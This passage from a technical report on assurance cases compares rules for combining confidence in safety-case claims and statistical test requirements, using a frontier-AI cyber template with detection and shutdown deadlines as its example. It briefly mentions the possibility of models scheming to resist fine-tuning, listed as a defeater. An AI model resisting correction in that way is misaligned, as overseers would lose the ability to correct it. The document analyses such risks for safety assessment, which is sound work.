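Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. All the questions appeared after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have read the answers. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the site, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The humans had an advantage, because the comparison used their last forecasts before each question closed, sometimes made with more than six months of extra news. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

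Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who says "40%" every time is perfectly calibrated. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the humans', so its good score may partly reflect caution. The panel differed most from the human forecasters on political and organisational questions, where events depend on strategic decisions and recent news. Whether executives would switch off a profitable system is a question of that kind.

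Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters in the cyber template were to hold up. The panel gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the worry that developers have incentives not to shut systems down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme to resist fine-tuning. Over ten repeated runs, the standard deviation for each defeater was between 4 and 7 percentage points.

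Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as a strength, and it does make the procedure easier for outsiders to reproduce. But fifty copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, so they can agree on a wrong answer. Giving more weight to copies that stick to their answers doesn't correct for shared mistakes. Barrett and colleagues suggest mixing models with human experts, who could supply recent information and specialist knowledge. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o-mini, so this test is weak evidence of how well they would do.

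### Multiplying confidence or adding doubts

With a probability on each leaf claim, the assessor can move up the tree. In a sound Assurance 2.0 argument, the subclaims S1 to Sn and the side-claim W together guarantee the parent claim. Confidence in the parent is therefore at least the probability that all of them are true:

P(parent) ≥ P(W and S1 and … and Sn)

Barrett and colleagues treat the two sides as equal, which assumes that the parent claim is false whenever any supporting claim is false. They then apply two rules from earlier work by Bloomfield and Rushby.

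The product rule assumes that the supporting claims are independent, so that learning whether one is true would not change confidence in the others. The probability that all are true is then

P(parent) = P(W) × P(S1) × … × P(Sn)

The sum-of-doubts rule starts from the ways the step could fail. The supporting claims are all true unless at least one is false. The probability that at least one is false can't be more than the sum of their separate probabilities of being false, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. So

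doubt(parent) ≤ doubt(W) + doubt(S1) + … + doubt(Sn)

or, written as confidence,

P(parent) ≥ P(W) + P(S1) + … + P(Sn) − n

If the right-hand side is negative, the assessor uses zero. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but the sum-of-doubts bound holds whether or not the claims are independent.

The two rules give nearly the same result when doubts are small. Two claims at 90% confidence give 81% by the product rule and 80% by the sum of doubts. At 60% confidence each, they give 36% by the product rule and 20% by the sum of doubts.

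To try the rules on the cyber fragment, Barrett and colleagues made up a probability for each of the seven parts that support its 7-day limit on detection and shutdown. They did not get these numbers from the language-model panel.

| Part of the argument | Claim given evidence | Side-claim about evidence | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
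| Revision within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| Removal within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| No delay between activities | – | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Main claim** | | | **0.17** | **0** |

The product is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.17. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the other rule gives −0.5, which becomes zero.

This zero is a lower limit on the probability that all seven parts are true, so it doesn't mean that the main claim is certainly false. The upper limit is 0.6, the probability of the weakest part, because all seven can't be more likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. Without knowing how the parts are related, an assessor can say only that the probability of all seven being true is between 0 and 0.6.

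### Why large safety cases get low figures

Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards. If the main claim in the fragment needs 95% confidence and all seven parts are equally strong, how strong must each one be? With p for the confidence in each part, the product rule gives

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

and the sum of doubts gives

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

Each part needs about 99.3% confidence. If confidence in one part were only 95%, the other six would have to be certain. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be extremely difficult to reach for any claim in the fragment, because the claims depend on how people and organisations behave and on AI systems that nobody fully understands.

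The whole allowance for doubt is 5 percentage points, and the parts have to share it, so a larger case leaves less for each. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, list the sizes of six published cases. On average they have 110 pieces of evidence, with a range from 54 to 165. Applying the product rule to cases of these sizes, and ignoring any doubt about side-claims, gives:

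| Case | Parts | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall | Overall confidence if each has 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber fragment | 7 | 99.27% | 93% |
| Fewest pieces of evidence | 54 | 99.91% | 58% |
| Average | 110 | 99.95% | 33% |
| Most pieces of evidence | 165 | 99.97% | 19% |

A board that wanted 99% overall would need about 99.99% for each piece of evidence in the average case.

Under both rules, confidence in the top-level claim depends only on the probabilities at the bottom of the tree. Rearranging the claims above them makes no difference, and adding any claim that is less than certain lowers the result. A developer who examines twenty hazards can therefore end up with less confidence than one who examines five, even if the longer analysis is better. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by raising a calculated value by hand, for example when an argument takes many small,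 well-justified steps instead of one large leap. Barrett and colleagues accept that this is useful but note that such corrections are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

### Choosing a rule to fit the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product rule or the sum of doubts for general use. In their December 2025 report, they describe the results as highly conservative, always very low for the top-level claim, and largely unaffected by the argument. They say this happens because logic requires all the subclaims in a group to be true, whatever the developer's reason for using several. That reason should affect the probability. Two subclaims might address different hazards, or they might be separate grounds for believing the same thing.

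Their new method keeps the logical check but calculates confidence differently. The assessor considers every scenario in which the parent claim would be false and estimates how many of them, weighted by probability, the subclaims eliminate. The answer depends on whether the subclaims eliminate the same scenarios or different ones. The assessor then multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim, and can still adjust the final figure by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby posted a revised version of the report in March 2026, again recommending the method in addition to the checks on logic and defeaters.

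**Diverse subclaims** support the same parent claim in independent ways. Bloomfield and Rushby use the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging instructions that should never run. Testing gives 95% confidence in this, and static analysis, in which a tool examines the program without running it, gives 90%. The claim remains in doubt only to the extent that both methods miss a problem, so the assessor multiplies the doubts:

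doubt(parent) = doubt(S1) × doubt(S2) × … × doubt(Sn)

Here the doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5%. The old product rule would have given 85.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone.

A side-claim must establish that the two methods are diverse and sufficient. If confidence in the side-claim is 90%, total confidence falls to about 89.5%, again below the 95% from testing alone. That seems too low if the only worry is that both methods might miss the same faults, because the test results would still support the top-level claim as strongly as before.

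Independence matters most when the separate confidences are low. With two subclaims at 49%, the rule gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they eliminate the same scenarios, to 98%, if they eliminate entirely different ones. The rule can also count the same confidence twice. If an assessor was 90% confident that the code was clean before seeing any evidence, and is still at 90% after static analysis, the analysis has added nothing. The combined figure should then be the 95% from testing, not the 99.5% the rule gives.

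When sources of evidence really are independent, combining them greatly reduces the confidence needed in each one. In the seven-part fragment, two independent sources at about 91.5% confidence each could replace each single source at 99.3%. In a case with 110 parts, two at about 97.8% each could replace each single source at 99.95%.

**Partitioned subclaims** each deal with a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard or one component. The assessor gives each part a weight for its share of the total risk and takes the weighted average:

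P(parent) = w1 × P(S1) + w2 × P(S2) + … + wn × P(Sn)

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, another for 30%, and everything else, including both hazards at once, for 10%. Confidence in the three corresponding subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The average, weighted by share of risk, is 90.5%. Multiplying this by the 99% confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete gives 89.6%.

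Whether an average is appropriate depends on the parent claim. If the claim is that the system will cope with whichever hazard it meets next, and the weights are the chances of meeting each one, the average is the right probability. If the claim is that the system can cope with every hazard, a single exception makes it false, so the assessor needs the probability that all the subclaims are true.

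The top-level claim in the cyber template depends on two claims, one about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks. If confidence in each is 95%, averaging gives 95%, while the product rule gives about 90%. The product rule seems to fit this claim better, because either kind of attack could by itself make the risk unacceptable.

Subclaims are **contained** when one eliminates every scenario the others do and more. The others add nothing, so confidence in the parent claim equals the highest confidence in any single subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby see little reason to build such an argument. However, the rule gives a cautious answer when a developer hopes that subclaims are diverse but can't show that they are independent.

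**Cumulative subclaims** build on each other in sequence, and all of them have to hold. The assessor multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(parent) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1 and S2)

This differs from the product rule because each later estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply all the rules to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Rule | Relation between subclaims | Confidence in parent |
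|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | Any; all must be true | 0.55 |
| Product | Independent; all must be true | 0.612 |
| Cumulative | Each depends on the earlier ones | 0.761 |
| Simple average | Separate parts with equal weights | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | Separate parts with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Contained | The strongest covers everything the others do | 0.9 |
| Diverse | Independent support for the same claim | 0.997 |

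The cumulative figure also depends on two conditional probabilities, which Bloomfield and Rushby set at 0.89 for the second subclaim and 0.95 for the third. The three inputs to the two averages measure confidence within each part of the problem.

The doubt at the top of the table, 0.45, is 150 times the doubt at the bottom, 0.003. A board that required 95% confidence would accept the parent claim under the diversity rule and reject it under every other rule. The assessor therefore has to justify the choice of rule as carefully as the probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying several rules when nobody knows how the subclaims are related, and investigating further if the choice changes the result a lot.

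### The cyber fragment again

Bloomfield and Rushby used the revised method to check the calculation for the cyber fragment. The fragment's subclaims are cumulative. The developer can't update the safety case within 5 days of detecting an attack without detecting it, and the deadline for removal starts only when the top-level claim has become false. The wording of the subclaims already makes the later probabilities conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying them is exact here and doesn't require the subclaims to be independent.

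Bloomfield and Rushby get about 22% because they leave out the side-claim that there are no delays between the activities. Including it at 80% confidence gives the same 17% as before. The low result therefore comes from the inputs. Even if all seven parts had 90% confidence, overall confidence would be only 48%.

Confidence in the main claim could still be higher than 17%, because the calculation gives the probability that every activity meets its own deadline, while the main claim requires only that the activities take no more than 7 days in total. If detection took 2 days, revision 3 and removal 1, the detection subclaim would be false, but the system would still be offline on day 6. To find out how much higher the confidence should be, an assessor would have to estimate how long each activity might take and add up the times.

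The developer could also raise confidence in the main claim by adding diverse evidence. To detect new attacks, Barrett and colleagues suggest automated analysis of dark web chat groups and information shared by companies' security centres. If each source gave 60% confidence by itself and the two were independent, using both would raise confidence in detection given the evidence from 60% to 84%, and confidence in the main claim from 17% to 24%. If the assessor instead treated both sources as necessary, confidence in the main claim would fall to about 10%.

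### Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory

Some arguments have more complicated dependencies than these rules can handle. Barrett and colleagues note, for example, that the same team and budget might support detection, revision and removal, so a staff shortage would weaken all three. A Bayesian network can represent such dependencies. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain statement and each arrow shows that one statement affects the probability of another. The assessor supplies the conditional probabilities, and software updates the probabilities across the network when any statement turns out to be true or false.

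Bloomfield and Rushby built a small network for software testing. Testers use an "oracle" to decide whether a program's output is correct. An error in the specification can affect both the program and the oracle, so a faulty program can pass its tests because the oracle contains the same mistake. In the network, the weak oracle limited how much a successful test could prove. Adding a check that the specification was testable made a faulty program much less likely to pass.

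An ordinary argument tree doesn't record such connections, so software can't generate a useful network from it. Someone who understands the system has to draw the network. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend networks only for steps with complex dependencies. In a network, a claim that depends on n true-or-false subclaims needs 2ⁿ conditional probabilities, or 1,024 for ten subclaims. Simplified networks need only n + 2 settings per claim, but they restrict how the subclaims can interact.

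Dempster-Shafer theory accounts for missing knowledge by letting an assessor assign some belief to a claim being true and some to its being false, and leave the rest uncommitted. For a claim about detection, they might assign 0.6 to true and 0.1 to false, leaving 0.3 uncommitted. The "belief" in the claim is then 0.6, and its "plausibility", which includes the uncommitted part, is 0.9.

A related system, subjective logic, can calculate these quantities from counts of evidence. With r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* uses

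belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no evidence, uncertainty is 1. With 49 pieces of evidence for a claim and 49 against it, belief and disbelief are 0.49 each and uncertainty is 0.02. A single probability of 0.5 would not distinguish these two cases. Subjective logic also has separate operations for combining several sources about one claim and for combining different claims, similar to the distinction between diverse and cumulative subclaims.

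Bloomfield and Rushby think these theories are plausible tools for judging evidence but fit poorly with the logical steps higher in the argument. Researchers have also proposed many rules for combining beliefs without settling on one. Barrett and colleagues are more open to Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory where simple rules are inaccurate, as long as assessors check the logic first. But they value the simple rules because a decision-maker without technical training can follow the arithmetic.

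More detailed methods also take longer. For an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, Diemert and Weber estimate 14 hours of work with a Bayesian network and 26 hours with Dempster-Shafer theory. They did not time anyone doing the work, and their estimates assume that software defaults handle most settings in four steps out of five and that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes on average. Five minutes may be enough to check whether someone approved a document, but probably not to judge whether executives would take a profitable AI system offline.

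## Whether the calculated figure can be trusted

The rules for calculating confidence always produce a number, whether or not it can be trusted. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods and found little evidence that engineers could rely on any of them. They published a journal version in 2017, which Bloomfield and Rushby respond to in their 2025 report.

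### Twelve methods, nine counterexamples

Five of the methods use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or something related, and one uses weighted averages. For each method, Graydon and Holloway looked for evidence that it works. They then repeated the proposers' worked example and altered it to see whether the method would give an absurd answer. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, so that they couldn't be accused of misusing the method.

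Most proposers had offered only an example with a plausible result, but two groups had gone further. Cyra and Górski compared their method's output with the judgements of 31 master's students on a five-point scale. The typical difference was between 0.7 and 1.1 points, about as much as the students' own judgements varied when they assessed the same argument twice. This is encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the same experiment to set the method's parameters. Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and the other eight neither agreed nor disagreed, but seeing a presentation gave them little basis for judging this.

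Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the 12 methods. The other three were not tested, because two had no reproducible example and the third's example was unsuitable for altering.

In one counterexample, many strong subclaims hide a weak one. The parent claim is that the developer has dealt with all 21 identified hazards. When Graydon and Holloway replaced good evidence about one hazard with very bad evidence, the method's score for the parent claim fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score dropped to 0.079.

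Another concerns a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues for the claim that a system is safe because its hazards have been eliminated. Graydon and Holloway varied only the confidence that the list of hazards was complete. The last column shows what happens if one instead multiplies by that confidence, as Bloomfield and Rushby do with any side-claim:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence in safety, Zhao's network | Confidence in safety, multiplying |
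|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% | 0.09% |

The network gives 86% confidence that the system is safe even for someone who completely distrusts the hazard list. The fault is in a table of probabilities that puts the chance of the argument's premises being adequate at 80% or more even when the list is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues themselves called these numbers "very arbitrary".

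Some of the failures have nothing to do with probability theory. Nair's method scores a hazard log partly on whether it was independently checked and whether there is information about the staff's competence. Two incompetent engineers could get top marks by checking each other's work, because a record of their incompetence counts as information about competence. A method from the European SERENE project estimates the frequency and severity of a system's failures separately, so it gives the same result for a system whose most frequent failure is trivial and one whose most frequent failure is disastrous, although the second carries about a million times the risk.

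A method could give silly answers in odd cases and still be right most of the time. Graydon and Holloway accept this, but they want experiments or historical studies that show it. They also reject the argument that a doubtful number is better than none, because readers may trust a number more than they would trust an equally doubtful opinion in words.

### What the soundness check has to catch

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these absurdities come from calculating confidence in arguments that should already have failed the soundness check, which comes first in Assurance 2.0. Their reply depends on this check more for some counterexamples than for others.

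For the hazard list, it depends on the check very little. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no assessor would accept a side-claim with almost no confidence behind it, so the argument would never reach the calculation. But multiplying by confidence in the side-claim would fix the problem anyway, as the last column of the table shows. (They misquote the 0.1% as 0.01% and so get 0.009% instead of 0.09%.)

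Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. Suppose an argument covers 20 hazards with equal weights, and confidence is 95% for 19 of them and 10% for the last. Bloomfield and Rushby's weighted average is still 90.75%. Catching the weak subclaim therefore depends almost entirely on the soundness check, which should stop this argument because nobody would call a claim true at 10% confidence.

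If confidence in the last subclaim were 70%, whether it passed would depend on how much evidence the assessors require before they treat a claim as true. Assurance 2.0 lets them require less for less critical systems. If the subclaim does pass, the average is 93.75%, compared with 95% if all 20 were equally strong. Attaching probabilities will expose weakly supported claims like this one, as Bloomfield and Rushby say, but only to someone who reads the probability of each subclaim, because the top-level figure hardly changes.

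Bloomfield and Rushby don't apply the check strictly in their own examples. When they recalculated confidence in the cyber fragment, the detection subclaim had a confidence of only 48%. They should presumably have stopped there, since the subclaim was more likely false than true. They were only illustrating the arithmetic, but the example shows how easily someone can skip to the numbers. They also report no experiment on how reliably assessors recognise an unsound argument.

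The relabelled hazards raise a different problem, which Bloomfield and Rushby restate with two subclaims at 95% and 50%, averaging 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because subclaims should follow natural divisions and because ten small test campaigns would each justify less confidence than one large one. A simpler answer is to weight each subclaim by its share of the risk. If the first subclaim covers half the risk, its ten pieces together get half the weight, and the average stays at 72.5%. Graydon and Holloway had noticed that all the published examples used equal weights and that the papers gave no other guidance on choosing them.

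### When better knowledge moves the figure the wrong way

The product rule can penalise a developer for being thorough. With 99% confidence for each hazard, a safety case that covers five hazards scores 95%, and one that covers twenty scores 82%.

This comparison leaves out the side-claim that there are no other hazards. Anyone who knows about the longer list should have little confidence that the shorter one is complete. If confidence in completeness is 80% for the short list and 97% for the long one, overall confidence is 76% and 79%, slightly higher for the more thorough case. But a developer who has found only five hazards may not know enough to doubt the list. Their figure will then be too high, and searching further will lower it.

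Adding a second line of evidence can also lower the figure. When Bloomfield and Rushby combined testing with static analysis, confidence fell from 95% to 89.5%. They comment that diversity "adds little" when confidence in the side-claim is low, but here it reduced confidence. A developer who needed 95% would have met that threshold by stopping after the tests.

The calculation gives no credit for the 10% chance that the two methods are not diverse enough, although the testing would still be worth 95% then. Combining this with the 99.5% for independent methods gives

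0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%

So 89.5% is only a lower limit, and testing alone gives a higher one, 95%. An assessor with several valid lower limits should use the highest.

A fall in the calculated confidence is sometimes justified. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) reports Littlewood and Wright's finding that two lines of argument can justify less confidence than one. This can happen when the second casts doubt on part of the first, for example if static analysis revealed that the tests had missed a section of the program. An assessor therefore has to find out why the figure fell before deciding whether to believe it.

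The opposite error is more dangerous, because worse data can make a system look safer. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) explains how this happens when two satellites pass close to each other. Operators estimate the distance between them from imperfect tracking data. The satellites collide if the true distance is less than their combined radius. The standard calculation spreads probability in a bell curve around the estimated position and adds up the part where the satellites would collide.

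If the satellites are estimated to miss each other by 5R, the calculation gives these results:

| Standard deviation of the estimate | Probability of collision | Probability of no collision |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.0013% | 99.9987% |
| 3.5R | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 10R | 0.44% | 99.56% |
| 50R | 0.02% | 99.98% |

Worse data raise the calculated risk until the uncertainty reaches about 3.5R. Beyond that they lower it, because the probability is spread over such a large area that little of it falls inside the collision zone. At 50R, the calculated risk can't exceed 0.02% even if the best estimate is a direct hit. A NASA group that screens for collisions treats anything above 0.044% as high risk, so with data this poor it would never classify an encounter as high risk, although it would still monitor the encounter.

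The false confidence theorem generalises this. When people represent what they have inferred about a fixed fact from imperfect data with a probability distribution, there are always some false statements that will probably receive a high degree of belief. "These satellites will not collide" can be one of them. The probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to 1, so when poor data lower the first, the second rises, even though nobody has learned anything in favour of it.

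Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a region of uncertainty around each satellite and moving one if the regions overlap. With worse data the regions grow, so operators move satellites more often. The 99.98% could still be defended if known frequencies of close encounters showed that most objects with such uncertain positions miss each other, but the assessor of a new kind of AI system has no comparable frequencies.

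The theorem is about inference from data, so it doesn't directly cover an assessor's guess about whether managers would order a shutdown. But an assessor can make a similar mistake. If only a few of the many ways a system might behave are dangerous, an assessor who knows almost nothing about the system and spreads their belief evenly over all the possibilities will be highly confident that it is safe.

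### What practitioners think of the numbers

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar arguments in industries such as cars, defence, aviation and rail. The interviewees had an average of 16 years of experience with such cases. Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive opinion. Two had never heard of the methods and had no opinion, and the other three gave unclear answers.

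Several interviewees doubted that the methods give trustworthy results, and some said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Others thought a safety case contains too much detail to reduce to a figure, or that experts who understand their own processes well may still be bad at estimating probabilities for them. One imagined telling a regulator that they were 86% confident a system wouldn't harm anyone, and then having to prove where the 86% came from. Another pointed out that two assessors could enter completely different numbers, with no way to tell whom to trust.

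The one supporter, who had used a Bayesian method on a real system, found that experts give more useful judgements when asked to react to a figure, even an arbitrary one.

Only two of the 19 interviewees had used a quantitative method on a real system, and 11 of the 13 critics knew of the methods but had never used them in real work. Diemert, Shortt and Weber recruited from their own professional networks, so the 13 to 1 split may not hold for the whole profession. The interviews are better evidence of why engineers don't use the methods than of how accurate the methods are. Still, the critics' complaints about missing validation and unreliable inputs match what Graydon and Holloway found in the literature.

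All 19 participants relied on people reviewing the case, though one thought the industry puts too much faith in peer review. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only six said they had used any kind of confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy, whereas 14 had used one to communicate with managers, customers or others with an interest in the system.

Expressing confidence in words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961, understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Using numbers would at least have exposed the disagreement.

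### Judging an argument without a probability

The main test in Assurance 2.0 is qualitative. An argument must be "indefeasible", which means that no credible new information would change the assessment. Under this test, nineteen strong subclaims can't make up for a weak one, as they could in an average. But assessors can only consider information they think of, and they will probably think of the least for the newest technology.

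**Eliminative argumentation** builds confidence by listing reasons for doubt and removing them one at a time. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate it with a program made of four blocks of code, each of which might contain an error so gross that it would show up every time the block ran. One successful test runs through three of the blocks and so rules out such errors in them. If each block had a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an error before the test, the test raises the probability that the program has none from 99.6% to 99.9%. It also raises the number of doubts removed from 0 out of 4 to 3 out of 4. Goodenough and colleagues think the count gives a better idea of what the test achieved.

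But the count depends on how someone divides up the problem. The program has only two paths from start to finish, so an engineer who lists doubts by path would say the same test removed 1 of 2 doubts. One block remains untested either way. Goodenough and colleagues therefore warn against comparing counts between arguments. They also admit that their count treats likely and unlikely doubts alike.

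The list of doubts is more valuable than the count. A practitioner told Diemert, Shortt and Weber that the practitioner's company had produced a safety case for every release of its product, but found about 25 problems it had missed when it first searched systematically for doubts. About 12 were hard to fix. Other practitioners liked the method but complained that nobody knows when to stop looking.

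A third approach is to judge the **strength of the knowledge** behind a claim. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, let assessors mark a leaf claim as true or false only if the evidence meets four conditions:

- It points consistently in one direction, there is enough of it, and somebody has looked for counter-evidence.
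- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- It comes from a trusted source without a conflict of interest, or a trusted outsider has verified it.
- The methods behind it are recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have approved them.

Otherwise, the claim can stand as an assumption if the developer can enforce it or would notice in time if it became false. If neither is true, the claim is "uncertain". If a side-claim is false or uncertain, the claim above it is uncertain too, however good the other evidence is.

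Hafver and colleagues try this on a machine-learning tool for finding cracks in photographs. The tool did as well as human experts on the same images. But nobody had ruled out that experts would find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person, so the claim that the tool matches them remains uncertain.

This approach would sensibly treat "no collision" as uncertain, instead of 99.98% probable, when the satellite tracking data is very poor. It would also be strict in the cyber example, where a shutdown drill that a developer runs on itself fails the condition about conflicts of interest until a trusted outsider verifies it. Hafver and colleagues think nobody should accept an argument while any uncertainty remains, which for frontier AI might mean accepting hardly any arguments. They have not tested the method on real cases.

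### Gate, comparison or pointer

How accurate the figure has to be depends on how it is used. If a board uses it as an absolute gate, releasing a system at 99% and holding it back at 98%, claims scored at 99% need to be true about 99% of the time. Graydon and Holloway suggest the weaker test of checking whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. They note that this would be difficult because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential. None of the 12 methods came with such a study, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't supply one for their new method. They show that it avoids known absurdities, which is useful but provides little evidence that its figures are accurate, so using the figure as a gate isn't justified.

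When the figures are used to compare arguments, they can all be too high or too low as long as the better argument scores higher. Graydon and Holloway propose two tests. The first is that different people who apply a method to the same argument should get similar results, although this isn't sufficient, since a method that always gave "medium" would pass. The second is that different but equally acceptable arguments for the same system should score about the same. The product rule and the equally weighted average both fail the second test, because their results depend on how finely someone divides the hazards. It is therefore unsafe to compare the figures of two developers who structured their arguments differently.

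Comparing two versions of one argument is easier to defend. If the same assessors use the same rule and change only one thing, many of their errors will affect both figures alike. They still have to check that the change in the figure comes from the evidence rather than the rule, as the example of testing and static analysis shows.

The figure is most useful for finding weak spots, because this only requires assessors to rank the parts of the argument in roughly the right order. In Bloomfield and Rushby's software-testing network, for example, the check on the specification cut a faulty program's chance of passing its tests from 33% to 13%. They admit that the numbers were "plucked from the air", and argue that the relationships matter more than the values. An engineer who doubts the 13% can still learn that the way testers decide whether an output is correct deserves attention.

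Under the product rule, improving the part with the lowest confidence always has the most potential to raise the total, so an assessor can find that part by reading the list of inputs. In the cyber example, it is the link between the evidence and the claim about detection, at 60%. The assessor learns something new from the calculation only when the parts have different weights, support each other or share a common weakness. An average can hide the weakest part, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby still suggest running the product rule and the sum of doubts as a supplementary check.

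## How much testing a confidence level demands

For some leaf claims, an assessor can calculate confidence from test results instead of estimating it. The claim has to be about how often a system fails, and the tests have to resemble real use. A regulator can then tell a developer to keep testing until confidence reaches 99%, and the developer can work out in advance how many tests that will take.

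### Tests without a failure

Suppose a piece of software has the same probability x of failing each time someone uses it, and no use affects the next. It will pass n tests in a row with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. To support the claim that x is below some limit p, the developer needs enough tests that software sitting exactly at the limit would probably fail at least one of them. For confidence c, the chance that such software passes them all must be no more than 1 − c:

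(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

| Limit on the failure probability | Failure-free tests for 95% | Failure-free tests for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

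Claiming a limit of p with 95% confidence takes roughly 3/p tests. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 50% more tests, while making the limit ten times lower takes ten times as many.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a real case in which an electricity company offered to run a nuclear reactor's shutdown software through 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, to show that it would fail less than 1 time in 1,000. For 99% confidence, 4,603 failure-free runs would have been enough. The conditions were unusually good, because the company had a simulator that could produce emergencies with the same statistical pattern as real ones, and everybody agreed that the testers could tell whether the software had responded correctly.

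In the classical reading, the 99% describes the test, which software that fails 1 time in 1,000 would pass only 1% of the time. An assessor's confidence in the software can differ from that 99%. Suppose an assessor initially saw a 10% chance that the software was perfect and a 90% chance that it failed exactly 1 time in 1,000. After 4,603 passes, the assessor's confidence that it is perfect is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 92%.

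In the Bayesian reading, the assessor starts with a probability distribution over all the possible failure probabilities, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Wright use a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The assessor's confidence after n passes is then

P(x < p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹

and 4,602 tests give 99%, just one fewer than the classical answer. But the two readings agree only because of the uniform prior, which is a strange thing to believe. Someone who held it would think, before testing, that the software had a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting its target and an even chance of failing more than half the time.

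Littlewood and Wright also have doubts about the claim itself. If an assessor is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, the other 1% could be anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and certain failure. They would rather ask how likely the software is to get through its next m uses. With a uniform prior and n passes, the answer is

P(no failure in the next m uses) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

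After 4,602 passes, this comes to 99% for the next 46 uses, 82% for the next 1,000 and 50% for the next 4,603.

### After a failure

If the software fails during testing, the developer has to fix it, because no regulator wants to license a reactor with a known fault. The obvious next step is to treat the repaired software as new and require another 4,602 passes. This looks cautious, since the developer gets no credit for the tests the software passed before the repair.

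Restarting the test campaign after a repair can still be too lenient, because it also doesn't count the earlier failure. A developer whose repairs achieved nothing could keep restarting until the software passed by chance. Software that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing each campaign, so it has a 63% chance of passing at least one of 100 campaigns.

Littlewood and Wright keep both the failure and the earlier passes in the count, and assume that the repair has left the failure probability unchanged. Here are the total numbers of tests they require, including the failed ones:

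| Failures so far | For 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 | For a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

A late failure leads to a shorter second campaign than an early one. In the middle column, software that first fails on its 1,000th test needs 5,635 more passes, which is more than a new system would need. If it first fails on its 4,602nd test, it needs only 2,033 more.

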